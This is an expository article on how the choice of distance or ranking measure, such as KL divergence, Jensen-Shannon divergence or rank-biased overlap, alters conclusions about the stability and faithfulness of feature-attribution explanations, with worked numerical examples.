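# How the choice of distance measure changes findings about the stability and faithfulness of AI explanations

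## What is compared when an explanation is tested

Attributions, which are among the most widely used explanations of machine-learning models, give each feature of an input, such as a word, pixel or table column, a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. The true contributions are unknown, so researchers test attributions by comparing the explanations of two similar inputs, the explanations from two runs of one method, or the model's outputs before and after they delete a few words. Each comparison needs a distance measure, a rule that turns two explanations or two outputs into one number for how different they are. A similarity score serves the same purpose by measuring how alike they are. Researchers use many such rules, and a finding reached with one does not always hold with another.

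In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) give an example of an attribution. A patient complains of heartburn, choking at meals, stomach pain and vomiting, and a language model assigns a diagnosis. The attribution gives "heartburn" 1.77, "eat" 0.59, "vomit" 0.35, "choking" 0.26, "feel" 0.17 and "lot" 0.15, and the remaining words rank lower.

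The few features with the largest values form the head of an attribution, and the many with small values form its tail. Here the head is very short, because "heartburn" outweighs the next five words combined. Model outputs also have a head and a tail, since a model typically spreads its probability over a few likely outcomes and many unlikely ones.

The tail of a feature ranking is usually less reliable than the head. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several explanation methods 50 times on each case and found that features in the tail were harder to tell apart than features near the top. This is a reason to prefer measures that give more weight to the head, but not a decisive one, because an auditor may want to know whether an applicant's age influenced a loan decision at all, and age may be in the tail.

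### Where the numbers come from

Four sources of attributions come up again and again in the research.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produced the numbers for the heartburn message. The program makes many copies of the text with words removed at random, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The weights in the sum are the attribution, and the user can limit how many words it includes.

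SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's score is its average effect on the output over all the possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so most SHAP programs estimate the average from samples, and two runs can give different scores.

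A gradient heatmap shows, for each pixel, how steeply the output would rise or fall if that pixel changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Variants average the gradient over noisy copies of the image, or along a path from a blank image to the real one.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, compute attention weights for each word, which set how much the model draws on every other word. The weights for each word are never negative and add up to one, so researchers can treat them as a probability distribution and use distance measures made for probabilities to compare them.

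### Stability, manipulation and faithfulness

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the random seed or the model changes in ways that should not matter. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed an early way to measure it for similar inputs. In one of their examples, two photographs of a dog looked the same and the model gave the correct breed almost the same probability in both (0.7308 and 0.7307), yet the heatmaps explaining the two predictions were very different.

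A stability test compares one explanation with another, whether or not the input changes between them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns down a loan application. One run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same model and applicant, ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest instead.

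Manipulation means changing an explanation on purpose while the model's output stays almost the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made changes to a dog picture that were too small for a viewer to notice but made its heatmap resemble that of a cat picture. Showing this kind of manipulation requires comparing the new heatmap with the target heatmap, the new output with the old one, and the new image with the old one. The main comparison is again between explanations, but a loose standard for "almost the same output" would make an attack look stronger than it is.

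Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Every faithfulness test is indirect because no one can observe a model's "reasoning" and compare it with the explanation. Many tests compare the model's output before and after words are deleted from the input. They check whether the prediction changes when the words that the attribution ranks highest are deleted, or whether it stays the same when the lowest-ranked words are deleted.

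Other faithfulness tests compare explanations with each other. They assume that two models that make the same decisions, or two similar inputs with similar outputs, should get similar explanations. Researchers can therefore treat the same distance between two attributions as evidence about stability in one paper and about faithfulness in another. Some researchers also compare a heatmap with a region that a person has marked, such as the outline of a skin lesion. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, this comparison tests plausibility.

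### The steps of a comparison

A finding such as "this method is unstable" depends on a series of choices, and the distance measure is only one of them.

The comparison starts with the raw scores, which can differ without any error. Sarpong and Commey give a very simple example, a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature gets half the credit if the scores are measured from a starting point where both are zero, but the second gets all of it if the first is already 1 at the starting point. Comparisons of outputs depend on a similar choice, because a researcher who deletes a feature has to put something in its place. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests is highly sensitive to that replacement. The researcher must also decide what counts as the output, which could be the predicted class, its probability or the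 probabilities of all classes.

The next step is preprocessing, which papers often cover in a single line. Attributions can be positive or negative. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards a diagnosis of flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. If a researcher takes absolute values before comparing explanations, a feature that changes from strong evidence for a prediction to equally strong evidence against it appears unchanged. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) treats signed and absolute scores as distinct explanations, and the three gradient-based methods it tested did better with absolute values on all the datasets.

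Scaling also affects the comparison. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of image heatmaps, takes absolute values and then stretches every map to run from 0 to 1. This makes a map identical to a copy of it twice as strong, and one extreme pixel pushes all the others towards zero. Dombrowski and colleagues instead scaled each map so that its values summed to one. This keeps every pixel's share of the total, but many small values can together make up much of that total. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), a study of maps that predict where people look, had already warned that the choice of scaling can alter the influence of very high and very low values.

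Some researchers also apply a cut-off, keeping only the pixels above a certain value. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, did this with heatmaps for 500 skin images and measured their overlap with the outlines of the lesions. With the cut-off at 0.5, XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image, reached an overlap of 0.233, against 0.157 for LIME. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 lowered XRAI's overlap to 0.148 and left LIME's unchanged. LIME's lead of under 0.01 is too small a reason to recommend it, but changing the cut-off alone was enough to remove XRAI's clear lead.

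Some distance measures compare the sizes of the feature scores, some compare the order of the features, and some compare only which features rank in the top few. Hwang and colleagues used all three kinds on repeated runs of SHAP, because Euclidean (straight-line) distance can be small even when the top three features change. This can happen when many features have nearly equal scores, because a tiny change in the scores is then enough to reorder them.

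Using a distance to decide whether an explanation passes a test requires a threshold, and the literature offers little basis for choosing one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote that their measure had no single ideal value and used it only to compare methods. Burger and colleagues said that what counts as sufficiently different is subjective, and tried four thresholds from 30% to 60% similarity. Hwang and colleagues used a null reference, which is the distance expected from a stated random process, such as shuffling a ranking to a known degree. This gives the distance a scale, but someone still has to choose the random process. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather avoid yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. They argue that an explanation is an approximation, so a critic can always find a case where it fails, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input.

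Last, the researcher has to combine many examples into one result. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked for the worst case near each input, which gives a worse result than an average would. Hwang and colleagues counted the share of run pairs whose distance exceeded the reference, so a pair just above the reference counts as much as one far above it. The result also depends on the mix of examples. In Aksoy's data, the heatmap method Grad-CAM does better on average than another, Blur IG (0.115 to 0.098). On small lesions it does much worse (0.046 to 0.096), so Blur IG would have had the better average on a test set with enough of them.

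### What a change of measure can do to a finding

If a researcher changes only the distance measure and holds every other step fixed, the resulting number will nearly always change. That means little by itself, since the measures have different scales. The change overturns a finding only if it reverses the verdict, from "stable" to "unstable" or from "faithful" to "unfaithful", or if it reverses the order, so that a different method, model or explanation comes out better.

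The heartburn message shows the difference. Burger and colleagues replaced two words in it, one "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked", and ran LIME again. These are the top six words before and after:

| Position | Original text | Weight | Altered text | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | 1.77 | heartburn | 2.16 |
| 2 | eat | 0.59 | choking | 0.35 |
| 3 | vomit | 0.35 | puked | 0.34 |
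| 4 | choking | 0.26 | eat | 0.33 |
| 5 | feel | 0.17 | like | 0.11 |
| 6 | lot | 0.15 | pain | 0.09 |

How similar the two explanations are depends on the measure. Under rank-biased overlap (RBO) with the parameter p set to 0.5, they are 75% similar. RBO averages the overlap of two lists at increasing depths and gives more weight to the top. The explanations are 10% similar under the measure that the paper calls Kendall's tau, and 90% similar under a weighted Jaccard index, which compares the sets of words and counts each word by its original weight.

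All three numbers follow from what the measures count. RBO at this setting puts half its weight on the first position, where "heartburn" stays. The paper's Kendall measure counts the positions that hold the same word in both lists, whereas the usual one counts pairs of features in the same order. When one word moves up, every word it passes can therefore lose its match. Weighted Jaccard ignores order. The only word to disappear from the text is "vomit", which carried roughly a tenth of the original weight, so a similarity of 90% is about what one would expect.

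With p at 0.7 or 0.9, RBO gives 69% and 74%. Those are changes of size and nothing more, since all three RBO scores lie above the highest of the paper's thresholds, 60%, and the attempt to disturb the explanation fails under each. The Kendall score lies below the lowest threshold, 30%, so by that measure the same attempt succeeds at every threshold the paper uses. That is a reversal of verdict on a single pair of explanations. (How often it happens over many texts is a matter for the attack success rates, which come later.)

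The pair is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, a 50% threshold is not equally strict under every measure. The plain Jaccard index falls that low only if about a third of the words change, while the Kendall measure can do so after small shifts in position. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from using one threshold for measures that need different ones. Second, LIME's explanations vary between runs even when the text is unchanged. Burger and colleagues put the similarity between such runs near 70% for some datasets, so a score of 75% may have little to do with the replaced words.

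Changing the distance measure can also reverse which of two explanation methods ranks as more stable. Such a reversal doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is harder to explain away. An invented case with the same six words shows how it can happen. Between two runs, method A swaps the top two words, "heartburn" and "eat", and leaves the other four in place. Method B keeps the top two in place and reverses the order of the other four. The usual Kendall's tau counts all fifteen pairs of words equally. A reverses one pair and B reverses six, so A is more stable by this measure. Under RBO with p at 0.5, which gives more weight to the top of the list, A's two runs are 50% similar and B's are 92% similar, so B is much more stable.

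## How divergences weight large and small probabilities

Kendall's tau and RBO ranked methods A and B differently because RBO gives more weight to the top of a list. Measures that compare probabilities also differ in how much weight they give to large and small values, and simple algebra shows how much. Researchers can apply these measures directly to a model's output probabilities or to attention weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), for example, used total variation distance (TVD) for outputs and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for attention weights. Researchers first have to convert other attributions into shares that add up to one, which loses information.

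### The formulas

Let P and Q be two distributions over the same outcomes, with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ. In the table, Σ is a sum over all outcomes, abs is the absolute value, ln is the natural logarithm, and M is the midpoint of P and Q, which gives each outcome the average of pᵢ and qᵢ.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | ½ Σ abs(pᵢ − qᵢ) | 0 to 1 | The amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. |
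| KL(P, Q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) | 0 to infinity | How much worse, on average, Q predicts outcomes from P than P itself does. |
| KL(Q, P) | Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) | 0 to infinity | How much worse P predicts outcomes from Q than Q itself does. |
| JSD | ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M) | 0 to ln 2 (0.69) | The average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. |
| Hellinger distance | √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) | 0 to 1 | The straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, scaled to a maximum of 1. |
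| Euclidean distance | √(Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²) | 0 to √2 | The straight-line distance between the probabilities themselves. |
| Cosine similarity | Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²) | 0 to 1 | How closely two lists agree in direction, whatever their overall size. |

TVD also measures how well someone could guess from a single outcome whether it came from P or Q. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + TVD/2, so a TVD of 0.10 means being right 55% of the time.

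*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) credits JSD to Lin, who proposed it in 1991 because KL depends on which distribution comes first. *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) traces it to Sibson, who introduced it in 1969 as the "information radius".

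Papers scale these measures differently. Corander and colleagues leave out the factor of one half in TVD, so their version runs from 0 to 2. With base-2 logarithms, JSD runs from 0 to 1. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which uses pairs of heatmaps to train image classifiers, tries both JSD and its square root and notes that only the square root satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route).

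Taking the square root of the JSD to get a distance can't change which of two pairs is further apart, but it can change which method has the lower average. Suppose method X has a JSD of 0.04 on each of two inputs, while method Y has 0 on one and 0.09 on the other. X has the lower average JSD (0.04 versus 0.045), but Y has the lower average distance (0.15 versus 0.20).

### What a small shift adds

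Suppose the probability of one outcome changes from p to p + d, where d is small compared with p. This change adds |d|/2 to TVD and d² to squared Euclidean distance, regardless of the value of p.

For KL with the original distribution first, the outcome's term is p ln(p/(p + d)), which equals −p ln(1 + d/p). For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, so the term is close to −d + d²/(2p) when d is small relative to p. The −d parts sum to zero over all the outcomes, which leaves d²/(2p) for each. The other direction of KL gives the same approximation, so the two directions differ noticeably only when shifts are large relative to p.

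For JSD, each distribution is only d/2 from the midpoint, so d²/(2p) becomes d²/(8p), and the average of the two terms is also d²/(8p). Squared Hellinger distance adds d²/(8p) as well, because √(p + d) − √p is close to d/(2√p).

Cosine similarity gives no extra weight to changes in low-probability outcomes. A small shift in the probabilities lowers it by an amount that depends on the squared Euclidean size of the shift and on Σpᵢ², a single value shared by all outcomes rather than a separate term for each.

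The table below applies the formulas to an outcome in the head (p = 0.50) and one nearer the tail (p = 0.05), first for a shift of fixed size and then for a shift proportional to p.

| Measure | Shift of 0.01 at p = 0.50 | Shift of 0.01 at p = 0.05 | 10% change at p = 0.50 | 10% change at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
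| KL | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| JSD | 0.000025 | 0.00025 | 0.000625 | 0.0000625 |

Under KL and JSD, a shift of fixed size counts ten times as much at a probability of 0.05 as at 0.50, while a shift proportional to the probability counts ten times as much at 0.50. Whether these measures emphasize small probabilities therefore depends on the kind of change. Small random noise in the scores that a language model converts into probabilities tends to change each probability by a percentage of its value, so most of the resulting KL comes from the large probabilities.

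KL(P, Q) also gives little weight to differences within a tail that has low total probability under P. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which is about training a small language model to imitate a large one (distillation), splits KL(P, Q) exactly into three parts. The first is the sum of the terms for the k most likely outcomes, the second compares the tail's total probability under P and Q, and the third is the KL divergence within the tail multiplied by the tail's total probability under P. If that total is 1%, a large redistribution of probability within the tail, with an internal KL of 1, adds only 0.01 to KL(P, Q).

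### An example with three outcomes

The base distribution in this example is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). A head shift moves 0.10 from the first outcome to the second, giving (0.80, 0.19, 0.01). A tail shift moves 0.05 from the first outcome to the third, giving (0.85, 0.09, 0.06).

| Measure | Head shift | Tail shift | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0.10 | 0.05 | Head |
| KL(base, shifted) | 0.039 | 0.034 | Head |
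| KL(shifted, base) | 0.048 | 0.059 | Tail |
| JSD | 0.0106 | 0.0103 | Head |
| Hellinger | 0.1035 | 0.1042 | Tail |
| Euclidean | 0.141 | 0.071 | Head |
| 1 − cosine similarity | 0.0089 | 0.0018 | Head |

The head shift is twice as large as the tail shift under TVD and about five times as large under cosine similarity. The tail shift is clearly larger under only one direction of KL divergence, and slightly larger under Hellinger distance.

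The two directions of KL divergence give different values because each weights the log ratios by the probabilities in the distribution that comes first. The third outcome becomes six times as likely after the shift, so its log ratio has a magnitude of 1.79, the natural logarithm of six. Its weight is 0.06 when the shifted distribution comes first and 0.01 when the base does.

The two shifts have almost the same JSD. The third outcome's gain of 0.05 adds 0.0099, more than the 0.0091 added by the second outcome's gain of 0.10. The head shift has a slightly higher JSD only because it takes more from the first outcome. The formula d²/(8p) is inaccurate here because 0.05 is five times the third outcome's original probability. It would put the tail shift's JSD at about 0.032, three times the true value.

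Calling one direction of KL the head measure and the other the tail measure is too simple. *ToDi* (2025), another paper on distillation, shows that putting the large model first gives a stronger training signal for words whose probability the small model underestimates, while putting the small model first gives a stronger signal for words whose probability it overestimates. The paper also cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that, early in training, putting the large model first mainly teaches the head and putting the small model first mainly teaches the tail. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), however, argues that putting the large model first requires the small model to match the long tail too. These statements are compatible because, with the large model first, likely words have the most weight in the sum, but the term for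 any word, however rare, grows without limit as the small model's probability for it approaches zero.

*Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (2023), which proposes a stability measure for explanations of time-series models, uses Jensen-Shannon distance. It reports that in a preliminary experiment this distance emphasized the tails, while Hellinger distance was more sensitive to the center. The formulas don't support this as a general rule. The squares of the two distances give small shifts the same weight. When an outcome's probability rises from zero to d, that outcome adds d/2 to squared Hellinger distance but only about 0.35d to squared Jensen-Shannon distance.

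### Outcomes with zero probability

KL(P, Q) is infinite if any outcome that is possible under P has zero probability under Q. If the third outcome's 0.01 in the example is moved to the first outcome, KL(base, shifted) is infinite, while KL(shifted, base) is 0.010 and JSD is 0.0035. JSD stays finite because the midpoint of the two distributions gives some probability to every outcome that is possible under either one.

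*IHDec* (2026) uses JSD for this reason. The method removes one component of a language model's prompt, such as the user's messages, and measures how much the output probabilities change. *IHDec* also argues that JSD's fixed maximum makes scores comparable between components, and that removing a component has no natural direction. The last argument is weaker, because a researcher can reasonably treat the model's ordinary output as the reference and put it first.

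Many programs avoid infinite values of KL by adding a tiny constant to each probability, and the size of that constant affects the result. The eye-tracking benchmark described in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. With that constant, a pixel that has probability 0.001 in the true map and zero in the predicted one adds 0.029 to KL. With a constant of one in a million, the same pixel would add 0.007.

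The benchmark's results show how heavily KL can penalize values near zero. The researchers tested how well one person's gaze predicted where other people looked, and compared it with a uniform map, which gives every pixel the same value. Lower is better on all three measures used here. Under KL, the person's gaze did much worse than the uniform map (6.19 against 2.09), but under earth mover's distance, which accounts for how far apart pixels are, it did better (3.48 against 6.35). One person looks at only a few places, so the map has many values near zero, and KL becomes very large if other people looked at those pixels. In another test, the researchers set a quarter of the correct map's above-average pixels to zero. This raised KL to 2.55, worse than the uniform map, but TVD was only 0.22, against 0.67 for the uniform map.

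*Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) applies the same kinds of measures to explanations and repeats the warning that KL heavily penalizes very sparse maps. A method that highlights only a few pixels could therefore score badly under KL even if those pixels are among the most important.

### Why the bounds leave room for reversals

TVD limits how large or small JSD can be:

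TVD²/2 ≤ JSD ≤ ln 2 × TVD

The lower bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 × TVD². Corander and colleagues and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) both cite its standard source, Lemma 11.6.1 in Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory. The TVD between each distribution and the midpoint is half the TVD between P and Q, so each of the two KL terms in JSD is at least 2 × (TVD/2)² = TVD²/2.

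JSD is at most ln 2 × TVD. For a change of a given size, an outcome adds most to JSD when its probability is zero in one of the two distributions, and it then adds ln 2 times half the change. Summing this maximum over all outcomes gives the bound.

At a TVD of 0.10, the bounds allow JSD to be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.069. Going from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55) gives a value at the bottom of that range, while going from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 0, 0.1) gives one at the top.

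At a TVD of 0.05, JSD can be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.035, which overlaps heavily with the range for 0.10. In the example, moving 0.06 instead of 0.05 to the third outcome reverses the JSD order. The tail shift's JSD rises to 0.0132, above the head shift's 0.0106, although its TVD is still lower (0.06 compared with 0.10). The bounds guarantee that a change will have a smaller JSD than the head shift only if its TVD is below about 0.007.

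KL has no upper limit that depends on TVD alone. Corander and colleagues give an upper limit of 2 × TVD² divided by the smallest probability in the second distribution. For the head shift, this limit is 2, about fifty times the actual KL of 0.039. The limit is even looser for a language model, because its vocabulary contains many words with probabilities far below 0.01.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact when two distributions differ evenly across the vocabulary, but loose when the difference is concentrated in a few words. The paper therefore keeps separate bounds based on TVD and KL.

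### Turning signed attributions into a distribution

A researcher has to convert signed attributions to probabilities before comparing them with TVD, KL or JSD. Suppose the scores in the earlier flu example are 0.6 for "sneeze", 0.3 for "headache" and −0.1 for "no fatigue". Taking absolute values drops the sign and gives "no fatigue" a share of 0.10. Replacing negative scores with zero gives it no share, and such zeros can make KL infinite. A softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, gives it a share of 0.22.

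The softmax keeps the order of the signed scores, but its result depends on their scale. Doubling all three scores reduces the share of "no fatigue" to 0.14. The doubling does not change the shares from the other two conversions.

Conversion also makes features depend on each other. If the score for "sneeze" doubles and nothing else changes, the share of "headache" falls from 0.30 to 0.19 under the absolute-value method. The measured distance then includes a change in a feature whose score stayed the same. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity don't require conversion, but they still give little weight to small scores. Cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 for signed scores, is 0.96 if "no fatigue" changes from −0.1 to 0.1, but −0.57 if "sneeze" changes sign.

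Attention weights need no conversion, but their JSD can still be hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's attention with the eye movements of people reading the same sentences. Attention matched the readers better on one dataset by Spearman's rho, which compares rankings, but better on the other by JSD for three of the four eye-movement measures. The researchers concluded that the rankings agreed better on the first dataset and the sizes of the weights on the second. Another possible reason for the JSD result is that the weights were less evenly spread on the first dataset, where random weights also had a higher JSD from the model's attention (0.15, compared with 0.07 on the second).

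### Distances that use position

None of the measures in the first table accounts for where features are. If all the weight in a heatmap moves from one pixel to another, TVD is 1 whether the new pixel is next to the old one or in the opposite corner. Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of weight moved times the distance it travels. If the three outcomes in the earlier example were neighboring pixels in a row, the head shift would move 0.10 of the weight by one pixel and the tail shift would move 0.05 by two, so both would have an EMD of 0.10.

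A measure that accounts for position, such as EMD, can reverse a ranking given by one that doesn't, such as KL. In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) made images of simple shapes and used formulas to set the correct output, so they knew how important each shape was. One formula gave a weighted score and another a yes-or-no answer. When LIME explained the formulas themselves, its heatmaps were closer to the correct ones for the weighted score under KL (1.49 versus 2.34), but closer for the yes-or-no answer under EMD (0.039 versus 0.062).

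Zeros may be part of the cause, since the worst results came from images where covering every shape left the yes-or-no answer unchanged, which would give LIME nothing to highlight. When the researchers replaced the formulas with neural networks trained to imitate them, the reversal disappeared, and both measures slightly favored the yes-or-no task.

EMD is useful when a small error in location matters less than a large one, but it can favor vague maps. The eye-tracking researchers found that when people looked at several separate places, EMD gave a better score to a prediction between those places than to one that got some of them right. EMD also needs a meaningful distance between features. Pixels have one, but there is no obvious distance between the columns of a loan application, and neighboring words in a sentence can have unrelated meanings. A researcher could base the distance between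 words on their meaning instead, but the result would then depend on how similarity in meaning is measured.

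## How ranking measures weight the top and bottom of a list

Ranking measures use only the order of the features, so they need neither a conversion to probabilities nor a distance between features. Researchers usually sort each explanation's features by the absolute value of their scores, as Hwang and colleagues did with repeated runs of SHAP, and then compare the sorted lists. Sorting discards the sizes of the scores. In the heartburn message, the second-ranked word scored 0.59, so "heartburn" would come first whether it scored 1.77 or 0.60.

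### The formulas

In the table, n is the number of features, and rᵢ and sᵢ are the positions of feature i in the two lists. D is the number of discordant pairs, which are pairs of features that appear in opposite order in the two lists. m(d) is the number of features that appear in the first d places of both lists.

| Measure | Formula | Range | What it ignores, besides the sizes of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
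| Kendall's tau | 1 − 4D/(n(n − 1)) | −1 to 1 | Whether a pair is near the top or the bottom |
| Spearman's rho | 1 − 6 Σ(rᵢ − sᵢ)²/(n(n² − 1)) | −1 to 1 | Whether a move is near the top or the bottom |
| Spearman's footrule | Σ abs(rᵢ − sᵢ) | 0 to n²/2, rounded down | Whether a move is near the top or the bottom |
| Top-k overlap | m(k)/k | 0 to 1 | Order within the top k, and everything below it |
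| Top-k Jaccard | m(k)/(2k − m(k)) | 0 to 1 | Order within the top k, and everything below it |
| Average overlap | (1/k) Σ m(d)/d, for d from 1 to k | 0 to 1 | Everything below the top k |
| RBO | (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ m(d)/d, for d from 1 upwards | 0 to 1 | Nothing entirely, but low positions count very little if p is small |
| Weighted Kendall | 1 − 2 × (weight of discordant pairs)/(weight of all pairs) | −1 to 1 | Depends on the weights |

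For the same k, top-k overlap and the Jaccard index always rank comparisons in the same order, but their values differ. Two explanations that share four of their top five features have an overlap of 0.80 and a Jaccard index of 0.67.

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) used average overlap, among other measures, to study the stability of feature rankings. Average overlap gives more weight to the top of a list without an extra parameter, because the feature in first place counts at every depth, while the feature in tenth place counts only from depth ten. When the measure covers the top 10 features (k = 10), first place has 29% of the weight and tenth place has 1%.

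### Why the tail dominates Kendall's tau

Tau counts every pair once, and most pairs in a long list contain no important feature. A text of 179 different words has 15,931 pairs. Of these, 14,196 (89%) contain no top-ten word, 1,690 (11%) combine a top-ten word with a lower-ranked one, and only 45 (0.3%) contain two top-ten words.

If a second explanation reverses the order of the top ten words and leaves the rest alone, tau is 0.99. If it instead keeps the top ten in place and shuffles the other 169 at random, tau averages 0.11, even though someone who reads only the first ten words would see no change.

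Rho has the same problem. It is above 0.99 when the top is reversed and about 0.16 when the tail is shuffled. The sum of its squared rank differences is twice the sum, over all discordant pairs, of the number of places between the two features in the first list. Rho therefore penalizes long moves more than tau does, but a move of a given length has the same effect on rho anywhere in the list.

The footrule is even closer to tau, since it always lies between D and 2D. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, criticized both measures for comparing search results, because a change among the first results matters more than one among the last. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, made the same objection for explanations, because swapping the first two features changes tau and rho exactly as much as swapping the last two.

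### How much weight RBO gives the top

*A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) for comparing lists that are incomplete or share only some of their members, such as the results of two search engines. RBO is based on a model of a user who reads down a list and, after each item, continues with probability p.

The weight of the comparison at depth 1 is 1 − p, which is one half when p is 0.5. The first feature has a larger share than that, because it also belongs to every deeper comparison. The share of the total weight on the first k places is

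In rank-biased overlap, where the parameter p (between 0 and 1) sets how slowly weight declines down the list, the first k ranks carry this share of the total weight: 1 − pᵏ⁻¹ + ((1 − p)/p) × k × (ln(1/(1 − p)) − Σ pⁱ/i), with the sum running from i = 1 to k − 1.

| p | First place | First 2 | First 5 | First 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 52% | 73% | 94% | 99% |
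| 0.9 | 26% | 41% | 67% | 86% |
| 0.98 | 8% | 14% | 27% | 42% |

About 86% of the weight falls on the first 1/(1 − p) places, which is five places at p = 0.8, ten at 0.9 and fifty at 0.98. *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (2013), which compared rankings of the tags people attach to web pages, found that its results stayed essentially the same unless p was below 0.5, when the scores fluctuated more.

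Researchers have chosen p in different ways. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) derived a value of about 0.9 from how often people click on results at each position. Hwang and colleagues set p to 1 − 1/n, which gives 0.875 for a dataset with eight features and about 0.94 for one with sixteen. This choice spreads the weight over the whole list, so the top feature counts for less in datasets with more features. Two studies that both report "RBO" can therefore differ greatly in how much weight they give the top of the list.

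The formula also needs a closing term for short lists, because its sum runs to infinity. If a researcher stops the sum at ten features with p at 0.9, two identical lists score only 0.65. Hwang and colleagues add pⁿ times the overlap at the last depth, n, which brings identical lists up to 1. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) gives a formula for lists of thirteen without such a term. It sets p to put 86% of the weight on the first five places, which implies a p of about 0.8 and a maximum score of about 0.95.

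### Weighted versions of Kendall's tau

A researcher can keep tau's pair counting but emphasize the top of the list by giving each pair of features a weight. According to *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014), Shieh proposed one of the first general schemes of this kind and concentrated on weights that are the product of two numbers, one for each feature. If each number is 1 divided by the feature's original position, the pair in first and second place has a weight of 1/2, while the pair in ninth and tenth place has a weight of 1/90.

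Kumar and Vassilvitskii allow weights for features as well as positions, so a researcher could use the attribution scores as feature weights. In the heartburn message, reversing "heartburn" and "eat" would then add 1.77 × 0.59, or 1.04, to the distance, while reversing "feel" and "lot" would add 0.17 × 0.15, or about 0.03. This restores some of the information that ranking discards. Their framework can also account for similarity between items, which would help if one explanation contains "vomit" and the other "puked", because most ranking measures treat these as unrelated words.

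### An example with ten features

Suppose an explanation ranks ten features from 1 to 10. Change A reverses the order of features 6 to 10. Change B moves the first feature to sixth place, which moves features 2 to 6 up one place each.

| Measure | Change A | Change B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.56 | 0.78 | A |
| Spearman's rho | 0.76 | 0.82 | A |
| Footrule distance | 12 | 10 | A |
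| Top-5 Jaccard | 1 | 0.67 | B |
| Top-6 Jaccard | 0.71 | 1 | A |
| Average overlap, k = 10 | 0.92 | 0.77 | B |
| RBO distance (1 − RBO), p = 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.20 | B |
| Weighted Kendall, weights from 1/position | 0.91 | 0.17 | B |

Change A reverses the order of the last five features, which makes ten of the 45 pairs discordant. Change B moves the first feature below the next five, which makes only five pairs discordant. By Kendall's tau, A is therefore the larger change, even though it leaves the top five features unchanged and B changes which feature is ranked most important.

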